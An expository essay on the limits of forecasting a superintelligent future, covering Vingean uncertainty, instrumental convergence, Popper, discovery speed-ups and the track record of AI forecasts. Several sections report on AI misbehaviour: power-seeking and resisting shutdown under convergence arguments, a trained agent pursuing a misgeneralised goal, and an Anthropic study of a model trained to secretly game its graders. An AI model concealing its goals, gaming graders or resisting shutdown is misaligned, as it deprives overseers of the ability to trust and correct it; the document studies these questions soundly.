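In the Elo rating system, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, with a gap of 400 points, and 1/1.01, or about 0.99, with a gap of 800. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can expect about nine points at a gap of 400 and about one point at a gap of 800.

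As the gap in skill widens, the weaker player finds the stronger one's moves harder to guess, but the result becomes easier to predict. It is hardest to predict between equals, where the formula gives 0.5. *Chess and Informatics* records that Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. That is the expected score for a lead of about 58 points, so nobody could have been very sure of the winner beforehand. Either of them would almost certainly have beaten a beginner, who would have understood far less of the play.

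Yudkowsky calls this state of knowledge Vingean uncertainty. According to the article *Vingean uncertainty*, we become less confident about a very intelligent agent's exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. The article explicitly rejects the view that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours.

Someone can know how a process will end without knowing its steps. The article illustrates this with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose a beginner assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, perhaps 5% to each of 20 legal moves. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. On every turn, the beginner has the same expectations about both opponents' next moves. Yet he should expect to lose to Deep Blue, and he has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

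When Deep Blue plays a move the beginner thought unlikely, he should conclude that the move is better than he realised, because Deep Blue compared it with the alternatives and chose it. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, since a lottery picked it. The beginner can't work out how good each move is, so a strong player's choice gives him information that his own list of probabilities doesn't contain. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* noted that a purely random opponent also makes unpredictable moves with a predictable result, except that you win. Surprising moves alone therefore don't show that an opponent is intelligent, and the forecaster has to know how it chooses them.

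People can sometimes predict exact moves too. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a reference site about AI theory, asked whether people could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. They could if they had the program, even with no talent for chess. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a clerk who handled one position a second would take more than six years to reproduce one second of its computation. Developers can get the same information much faster by running a second copy of a program and observing its behavior. AI companies test their models in roughly this way, and the tests are informative as long as they resemble the situations in which the model will later be used.

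### What the forecaster needs to know

Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict each turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport because the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. If he were wrong about what the friend wanted, the friend's skill would make his prediction worse.

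When something keeps adjusting its actions to reach a target, the outcome is easier to predict than the actions, whether or not it has a mind. One commenter on the essay makes the comparison with a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature is easy to predict.

A forecaster has to know a system's goal in some detail. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat leading professionals at the board game Go, it played moves that they took for mistakes. The professionals expected a strong opponent to build up visible territory early, according to the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. But AlphaGo chose its moves to win, and territory mattered only as far as it helped with that. Someone who thought AlphaGo's goal was to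 take as much territory as possible would still have picked the right winner but would have been wrong about how the board would look.

Forecasting is also unusually easy in chess and Go because the list of possible actions is short. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Nobody could list the possible actions of a superintelligence that acts in the world.

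A goal usually covers only a small part of the result. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives tumours to every living person because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials. A forecaster who knew the goal and trusted the system's ability would have predicted the cure but missed the tumours. This problem hardly arises in chess, because nobody cares what happens to the pieces after the game. The chess example therefore shows that we can know something about what a smarter mind will bring about, but it doesn't show that we can know the things we care about most.

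### Bostrom's tracks

If results follow from goals, anyone who knew the goals of the first superintelligence would know a good deal about the future. Bostrom made this argument, which he called the track hypothesis, in his 1998 comments on Vinge. He argues that people should be able to influence the first superintelligence's values because they will build it, and that its technology will be advanced enough to make the world conform to those values. He suggests that the likely values are fairly few because they will be those of the most influential people at the time. Each of these values has an arrangement of the world that satisfies it best, which Bostrom calls an attractor. In his view, once events are on the track towards one attractor, they will continue until they reach it.

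If Bostrom is right, the world after the singularity depends on a human decision, which makes it partly predictable. To forecast it, we would study what the people likely to build superintelligence want.

He acknowledged that even if we knew the winning value, we might not be able to predict much, because it could be very hard to work out which physical arrangement would best satisfy it. For example, nobody knows what the universe would have to look like to contain as much pleasure as possible. He added that we might know such a future in the abstract without being able to imagine living in it. And if several independent superintelligences competed, no single value would determine the outcome, although he thought economics would still let us predict some of their behaviour.

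The weakest part of his argument now is the assumption that a superintelligence would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. Developers train today's models on examples and rewards, then examine them to see what they have learned, rather than coding values in directly. Even if every engineer did the job competently, a model could end up with aims that nobody chose, so knowing what its creators intended gives only a first guess at them.

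### Aims that many goals share

Some theorists have tried to predict a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its final goals. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would have reasons to acquire resources and computing power. He called such tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims because these make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips could both use more electricity, and neither can work once it is switched off. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), presents mathematical models in which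 Omohundro's conclusion holds.

*Vingean uncertainty* applies the same idea to a giant alien machine found by explorers. They might recognise superconducting cables and infer that the machine moves electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power is for.

A simple example shows the mathematics behind the idea. Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we know nothing about its preferences and treat every ranking of the ten outcomes as equally likely, there is a 90% chance that its favourite is one of the nine. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved far more general theorems of this kind in 2021. But the 90% figure comes entirely from treating the preferences as random. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and a model they had successfully trained to accept being switched off would be an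 exception.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people have drawn far too much from such results. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that an agent will not necessarily seek power just because power would help it reach its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Predicting catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many kinds of agent would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad examines informal arguments for this claim as well as Turner's theorems, and finds that none of them establishes it.

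This criticism of the logic seems right, but it is not evidence that AI will behave well, because the bank example works only for an agent with other values that hold it back. Forecasters would have to know a given AI's goals to tell whether it has such values, and the convergence thesis was supposed to let them make predictions without that knowledge.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to reach a similar position. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. A large fortune gives more power than a small one, but it is unclear whether a fortune gives more power than a seat in parliament. The claim is more informative about agents that have a real chance of gaining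 nearly absolute power. If he is right, forecasts based on shared aims would work best for the most dangerous systems and be of little use for ordinary ones.

### The goldfish dispute

All these forecasts assume that people could understand a superintelligence's goals if someone explained them. Vinge doubted this. In a 2008 interview, published after his death in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. This objection is more fundamental than the one about chess moves, because a beginner at least knows what checkmate is, while a goldfish has no concept of an interview and would not understand the goal even if told.

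Robin Hanson had replied to the comparison ten years earlier, in his comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998). He denied that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each unable to understand anything far above it. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem to have no abstract thought, whereas humans have language and logic, which can express a huge range of ideas, including ideas about minds unlike their own. Even quite stupid computer programs, he wrote, can handle almost anything if someone explains it to them in enough detail. He also noted that groups of people already understand and manage systems too complicated for any one member.

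Another participant, Damien Sullivan, compared the gap between human and superhuman minds to the gap between an old computer and a newer one with more memory and a faster processor. The old machine can run any program the new one can, with enough time and storage. A computer differs from a wristwatch in kind, and he saw no evidence that anything surpasses us the way a computer surpasses a watch.

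These replies make it hard to argue that superhuman minds must be incomprehensible to us in principle, but they are less helpful to forecasters. An explanation that takes a thousand years to read is useless in practice, and "enough storage" is a demanding condition for a human brain. Hanson also imagines somebody doing the explaining, whereas a forecaster has to anticipate a superintelligence's ideas before it exists. People may fail to think of an idea that they would understand once it was explained, just as medieval scholars could have understood electricity but did not predict the telegraph.

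In his response to the comments, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and said that he increasingly found a more level-headed view of superhuman minds plausible. He described a creature whose conscious mind was not much deeper than a person's but whose vast unconscious work gave it extraordinarily good intuition. People could imagine such a creature, since much of their own thinking is also unconscious. Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was prepared to defend a milder one, that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", as he wrote in his post to the discussion of 16 September 1998.

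In *Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), written nine days earlier, Hanson had already accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked to use the word. Hanson thought the real disagreement was about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants a billion years from now are hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a change that large within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

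In 2008, Vinge also raised the possibility that the problem would become irrelevant if people grew smarter along with their machines. He recalled the roboticist Hans Moravec telling him in 1982 that he intended to "ride that curve" and would find it quite clear what was going on. Growing smarter could help people who live through a slow transition, but it doesn't help anyone who has to make a forecast today.

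### Limits that bind any mind

We can predict some things a superintelligence could not do, because no mind could do them. Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. If special relativity is correct, for instance, nothing can send a signal faster than light. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away, so a superintelligence on Earth would have to wait more than eight years for a reply from there.

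Scientists can discover limits on what any machine can do without knowing how the machine works. In 1982, researchers showed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that makes perfect copies of unknown quantum states. They used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so the theories we already have may imply more limits that nobody has noticed. Mathematicians have also proved limits on computation. The Succinct Circuit Value problem is to work out the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. The time an ordinary computer needs for this provably grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length, so the problem can be infeasible in practice even for moderately long descriptions.

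Chaos also limits what a superintelligence could foresee. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates this with a pinball machine. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by 5^12, or about 244 million times, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of the disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the size of an atom, so no intelligence could predict a 13th bounce. A superintelligence might well still play better pinball than anyone alive, since it could correct the ball's course during the game.

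These limits are loose, however. We can predict from them that a superintelligence will not communicate faster than light, but not whether there will be elections, wages or people. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even now.

Nielsen also distinguished simulating a machine from understanding it. In an exchange with Hanson, he argued that a conventional computer the size of the universe could not simulate a modest quantum computer, which is in that sense incomprehensible to it. But in *Re: The Singularity*, Nielsen (1998) conceded that this kind of incomprehensibility would not hide the future from us. Physicists who could never reproduce a quantum computer's work step by step still know what it is for. If it factors a large number, they can check the answer by multiplying the factors together.

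### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Mathematics doesn't prove that a superintelligence would be unpredictable, although several writers have claimed it does. The theorems they cite are valid but address a narrower question.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953, Henry Rice extended this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "never outputs the number 7". Under Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

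Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to superintelligence in a 2021 paper. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether running it would harm people. Take any program T and write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can do no damage, and then harms people if T ever stops. The new program harms people only if T stops, so checking it for harm would also determine whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

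The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on intelligence. T can be ten lines long, and the result applies to spreadsheets and pocket calculators as much as to superintelligence. A superintelligence could not build the perfect checker either. The theorem doesn't make superintelligent machines unknowable, because it applies equally to all software, and engineers prove useful facts about particular programs every day.

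The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Checking a particular program may be easy, as with one that prints "hello" and stops, or hard but still possible. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that a short program searching for a counterexample will run forever. A checker can also avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes answering "I don't know". If it approves only programs that it can prove safe, it will never approve a dangerous one, but it will reject many harmless ones.

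The practical obstacle for modern AI is that nobody has a precise mathematical definition of harm to people, or a way to prove much about a network of billions of learned numbers. This problem is serious, but unlike Turing's, it could shrink as methods improve. A passage quoted in Mind Matters (2019) says that people cannot verify that code will always behave well unless they run it and watch what it does. That slightly overstates what observation can show, since a thousand good runs are evidence about the next one but don't prove that the code will always behave well.

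The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has offered a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. If people could predict its every decision, they could make the same decisions themselves and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter. The proof generalizes the argument about Deep Blue's moves and has the same limit, since Yampolskiy accepts that Deep Blue's makers knew it would try to win.

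### Reading the goals of a trained model

How much anyone can foresee about superintelligence therefore depends heavily on whether people can find out a trained system's goals. Watching its behaviour may not reveal them, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Thorstad recounts an experiment from 2022 in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also picked up the goal of collecting keys for their own sake. When the researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. As long as keys were useful for opening chests, an observer would have had trouble telling whether the agent valued the chests or the keys.

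Thorstad doubts that advanced models will go wrong so crudely. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this to suggest that language models understand human instructions too well to carry them out in absurd ways. He also notes that most known cases of AI learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems.

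The exchange is good evidence that the model can identify what people consider right. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do with real power, since a model with bad aims and a good grasp of ethics could give the same answer. Thorstad acknowledges in the same paper that a system aiming to disempower humanity would gain little by announcing its plan. He also notes that, despite recent progress, researchers still find it hard to interpret the internal workings of even current models.

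In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could uncover a language model's hidden goal. They trained the model to do whatever it believed would score well with the automatic graders used in training, including things no user would want, and to keep this goal secret. They then gave the model to four teams that did not know the goal. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found it. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

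This is encouraging for a company that inspects its own models, but much less so for outsiders, who usually get the same access as the fourth team. The problem was also fairly easy. The model was no smarter than the people investigating it, and the teams knew to look for something wrong. Marks and his colleagues could confirm the right answer because they had planted the goal themselves. Nobody has that knowledge about an ordinary model, so a team that finds nothing can't be sure whether it missed something.

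## Why faster discovery shortens foresight

Even if researchers could read the goals of every AI system, the future might still be hard to predict, because people and machines would keep discovering things. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that new knowledge alone makes history unpredictable, no matter how fast discoveries come or how ordinary the minds behind them are. If discovery speeds up, we can't predict as far ahead.

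### Popper's argument

Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that social science can find laws of history and use them to foretell its next stages. He called this belief historicism, and Marx's forecast that socialism would replace capitalism was a prime example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps of the argument:

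1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is misguided.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper defended it by writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. Anyone who clearly understood in 1957 what the internet was and how it would work would already have had that knowledge, so it would not have been a future discovery.

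Popper admitted that this was not a proof, and he later published a formal one. He concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. If he was right, asking an AI for forecasts would not remove the problem, because the AI might foresee human scientists' discoveries but not its own.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births. Marx had a further difficulty, because capitalists could change their practices after reading his account of what would bring them down.

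Popper thought his conclusion ruled out predicting developments only to the extent that new knowledge affects them, and he accepted economic predictions about what will happen under stated conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that astronomers can predict eclipses without such conditions because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself. He also warned against treating trends as laws, since a trend can end when the conditions behind it change, as hyperbolic population growth did.

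The usual reply to Popper is that people can foresee broad features of the future without foreseeing particular discoveries. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Taylor, in *Flogging a Straw Man*, accepts that nobody can know a society's exact future state, but thinks societies might still pass through recognisable stages, as living things do.

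Mises Wire puts more weight on another objection, that step 2 is true only by definition. A professor can truthfully tell students that they won't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know, but that doesn't mean the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, defining future knowledge as knowledge that nobody has yet doesn't tell us how much of it there will be.

This objection defeats Popper's claim to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons". He still has a good empirical point, since discoveries have repeatedly surprised people. But they surprised people in 1800 and in 1957 too, so his argument gives no reason for foresight to fail at one particular date. Foresight would get worse only if new knowledge arrived faster or had larger effects.

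### Dividing the horizon by the speed-up

Imagine that forecasts about technology and its effects remain useful for 20 years at the present pace of progress. (The number is only for illustration.) If the forecasts fail because of discoveries made in the meantime, then what matters is how much discovery happens, not how many years pass. At ten times the pace, 20 years' worth of discovery takes two years:

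calendar horizon = horizon at the old pace / speed-up

A more cautious forecaster would have an even shorter horizon. Fisher and Severini note in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the economist Daron Acemoglu refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead. If discovery became ten times faster, his ten-year limit would shrink to one year.

Even a threefold speed-up would shorten 20 years to less than seven. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that AI itself would soon progress that fast, making six years of advances in two, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026) that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

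The division applies only to forecasts that new discoveries would upset. Faster discovery doesn't change the length of a pregnancy or a four-year term of office. Some forecasts about technology also survive a speed-up if they are tied to something other than dates. Since 1976, the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, a price drop of roughly 27% for each doubling of capacity. Someone who relied on that pattern could predict the price at the next doubling without knowing which inventions would bring the price down. If discovery sped up, the prediction might still hold, but the doubling would come sooner.

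### A century of progress in a decade

The solar figures come from Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in 1929. In this timeline, a forecaster in 1925 who could foresee 20 years of ordinary progress would see only as far as 1927, around the time of the first bomb.

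People would not think any faster in such a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the decade to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. So even a forecaster who could still foresee 20 years' worth of progress would have much less time to work out what it meant.

Their case rests on how quickly research effort could grow. Human research effort rises by about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends multiply the number of AI workers of a given ability that can be run by about 25 each year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow far faster than it ever has.

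Ten times the progress takes much more than ten times the research effort, because discoveries get harder to make and each extra researcher working in parallel adds less. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would have to rise about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of progress in that time. In their conservative scenario, it rises about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. That is still a thousand times more than needed when they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided that AI matches human researchers and nobody agrees to slow it down.

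Critics object that this comparison counts improvements in AI software and hardware but ignores the better tools that human researchers also get each year. They add that the growth rates depend on one another, since companies would buy fewer computers if algorithms stopped improving. These objections make the exact figures less reliable, but the figures would have to be too high by several factors of ten to change the conclusion. The allowance for experiments is a more serious weakness, since a thousand times more thinking does little to help a team that must wait three years for drug trial results.

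MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics could raise the average even if medicine stood still, and that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. In mathematics, at least, AI's high test scores have now led to much real research, which critics could say was not yet true in 2025. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October published 722 manuscripts from the results. He also tracks a public table of the largest known networks with a limited number of links per point and steps between points, which covers 126 versions of the problem. By 7 October, contributors had broken 192 records this year, across 80 of those versions. DeBardeleben warns that the older entries are incomplete and that the table doesn't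 prove AI caused the rise in new records.

Mathematicians can search for a result and check it entirely on a computer. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expects other sciences to run short of beam time, telescope time and material samples, because a model can't produce new measurements by reasoning alone.

The average pace of discovery is a poor guide to any particular forecast. If half of all fields moved 19 times as fast and the other half did not speed up, the average speedup would be tenfold. A 20-year forecasting horizon would shrink to about a year in the fast fields and stay at 20 years in the slow ones, except where discoveries in one group affected the other.

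Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted a century of biological progress in five to ten years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) derives a similar figure from Amdahl's law, under which instant code at most doubles output when coding is half the job. If 10% of research consists of insights that have to come one after another, research can go at most ten times faster. But the 10% is an assumption. At 20% the limit is five times, and at 5% it is twenty. A faster mind could also have these insights more quickly, so even a correct percentage would not give a firm ceiling.

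### If history is chaotic

Speed would shorten foresight in the same proportion if history were chaotic like the pinball machine, with small errors growing exponentially. An initial error e₀ that grows at rate λ becomes e₀e^(λt) after time t. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, which happens at

horizon = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

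Better measurement extends the horizon only a little, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of accuracy. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. If errors double every two years, λ is about 0.35 per year, and a forecaster who can tolerate an error a thousand times the initial one can see about 20 years ahead. Making the initial measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only about 20 more years.

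When everything in the system happens ten times faster, λ is ten times larger and the original forecast horizon of 20 years shrinks to two. To restore the 20-year horizon through better measurement alone, the forecaster would have to make the initial error about 10^27 times smaller, which is far beyond any improvement in data collection.

Some historical events seem to depend on very small causes. In an 1873 essay quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell listed the spark that kindles a forest and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov persuaded his captain, who wrongly believed that war had begun, not to launch a nuclear torpedo. If he had failed, the rest of the century might have been very different.

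Other events would probably have happened anyway. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently calculated where Neptune had to be. If either had never worked on the problem, astronomers would still have found the planet at about the same time. A forecast can therefore be wrong about who makes a discovery and still be right about what people will know ten years later.

Nobody has measured a λ for history, and there may not be a single one to measure. Even in a chaotic system, some broad features remain predictable. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but they can say that July will probably be warmer than January. In one respect, though, history may be harder to predict than a chaotic system. A weather forecaster knows in advance which quantities to track, such as pressure and temperature, whereas new knowledge can add things to history that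 no earlier forecaster knew to track. This is Popper's point again, and more precise data about the present would not solve the problem.

### Fog or wall

In 1983, Vinge wrote of "a stone wall set across any clear view of our future". Hanson replied in 1998 that he saw no sharp horizon, only a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". Faster discovery supports Hanson's picture, because it doesn't make every question unpredictable at the same time. How far ahead we can predict depends on how much new knowledge affects the question and how much error the person asking can accept.

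From a distance, though, fog can look like a wall. Take forecasters who can see 20 years of ordinary progress ahead, and let the pace jump tenfold on a certain day:

| When they make the forecast | How far ahead they can see | Where their view ends |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years before the jump | 20 years | The day of the jump |
| 10 years before | 11 years | 1 year after it |
| 5 years before | 6.5 years | 1.5 years after it |
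| On the day | 2 years | 2 years after it |
| 5 years after | 2 years | 7 years after it |

During the 20 years before the jump, the furthest date they can foresee moves forward by only two years. Something would seem to block their view just beyond that date, much as it seemed to Vinge's science-fiction writers. After the jump, the furthest date they can foresee again moves forward by a year every year.

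Faster progress would make it impossible to forecast past a fixed date only if the pace became infinite on that date, as it does in a hyperbolic equation. An unlimited amount of progress would then come before the date, and a forecaster who can foresee only a limited amount could not predict anything beyond it. In practice, bottlenecks keep the pace finite, which preserves some foresight.

Hanson took Vinge to expect a billion years of change within five years, which would require progress to become 200 million times faster. A tenfold speed-up starting now would bring the technology otherwise expected in 2126 by about 2036. That would leave people little time to prepare, but it would be a much smaller break than Vinge described.

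## How forecasts about AI have turned out

If the future will soon become unpredictable, forecasts about AI should already be getting worse. Faster discovery reduces how far ahead people can forecast even before that point, so three-year forecasts should be less accurate now than they were ten years ago. Researchers can check this because writers have been predicting when advanced AI will arrive since the 1960s, and forecasters have given probabilities on hundreds of precise questions since 2022.

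The oldest forecasts are hard to score. Nobody built Good's ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but he had called it only "more probable than not", which allowed for almost a 50% chance of failure. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023, but he also gave a looser window, which runs to 2030 and could still prove right. Neither man gave a percentage, and even if they had, we could judge little about their skill from one forecast each.

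### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated when the things she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, the things she gives a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten, and so on. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. In a city where it rains on 40% of days, someone who forecasts a 40% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

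The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

For example, in 2022 a group of experts gave an 8.6% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. A group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the scores are

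experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84

superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95

Both scores are very bad. If AI had failed, the experts would have scored 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.0005, so the superforecasters' lower probability would have improved on the experts' score by less than 0.01. Instead, their score was about 0.12 worse.

One bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster was unreasonable, since events with a 2.3% chance do happen about once in 43 tries. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q. Her average score over many such events is

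p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is her own error, which is zero when q equals p. The second term doesn't depend on her skill, and it is largest when p is one half. The moderate version of the unpredictability claim implies that the second term will grow, while the strongest version implies that no one can estimate p at all. Worsening scores alone would not show whether the world had become harder to predict or the forecasters had become worse at predicting it.

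Counts of hits and misses are even less informative. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The forecasts came without probabilities, so we can't tell whether this is a good record on unlikely events or a poor one on near-certain ones.

### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions about the near and distant future and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the organisers' first scores, which cover the 38 short-range questions that had answers.

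On AI, both groups expected much slower progress. The table gives the probability that each group had put on the result that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

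The participants expected far too much progress on green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

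Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. So most of the outcomes in the tournament were quite predictable between 2022 and 2025, and the serious surprises were mostly in AI.

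It is harder to say whether AI forecasts have got worse over time. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades an earlier survey, in which AI experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concludes that overall they got the pace "just right". The 2022 results look worse, but this is only weak evidence of the decline that the unpredictability claim implies. The two groups answered different questions over different periods, and by the article's own account, deciding when AI first achieved something is subjective.

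The misses may also reflect fewer separate mistakes than they seem to. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports an argument that because AI's abilities rise together, a forecaster who is too pessimistic about one will be too pessimistic about nearly all of them. On this view, people made one large mistake about the years 2022 to 2026, and there is no reason to expect them to repeat it. The article's other explanation is that good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly, a method that works badly for AI. These explanations lead to different expectations, so forecasts made since 2022 can help distinguish them.

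### Forecasts of the pace of progress

Forecasts about AI predict how fast its abilities will improve, what it will discover, or how it will affect society. Forecasts about the speed of improvement are the easiest to check because developers frequently publish test results.

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, began a survey about AI progress in 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

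| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

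This is a good record for a year in which some scores more than doubled. Some respondents had extra help, because the organisers updated the starting figures after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the scores on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to about 72%. The worst forecast, on Cybench, seems to have come partly from many respondents' mistaken belief that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

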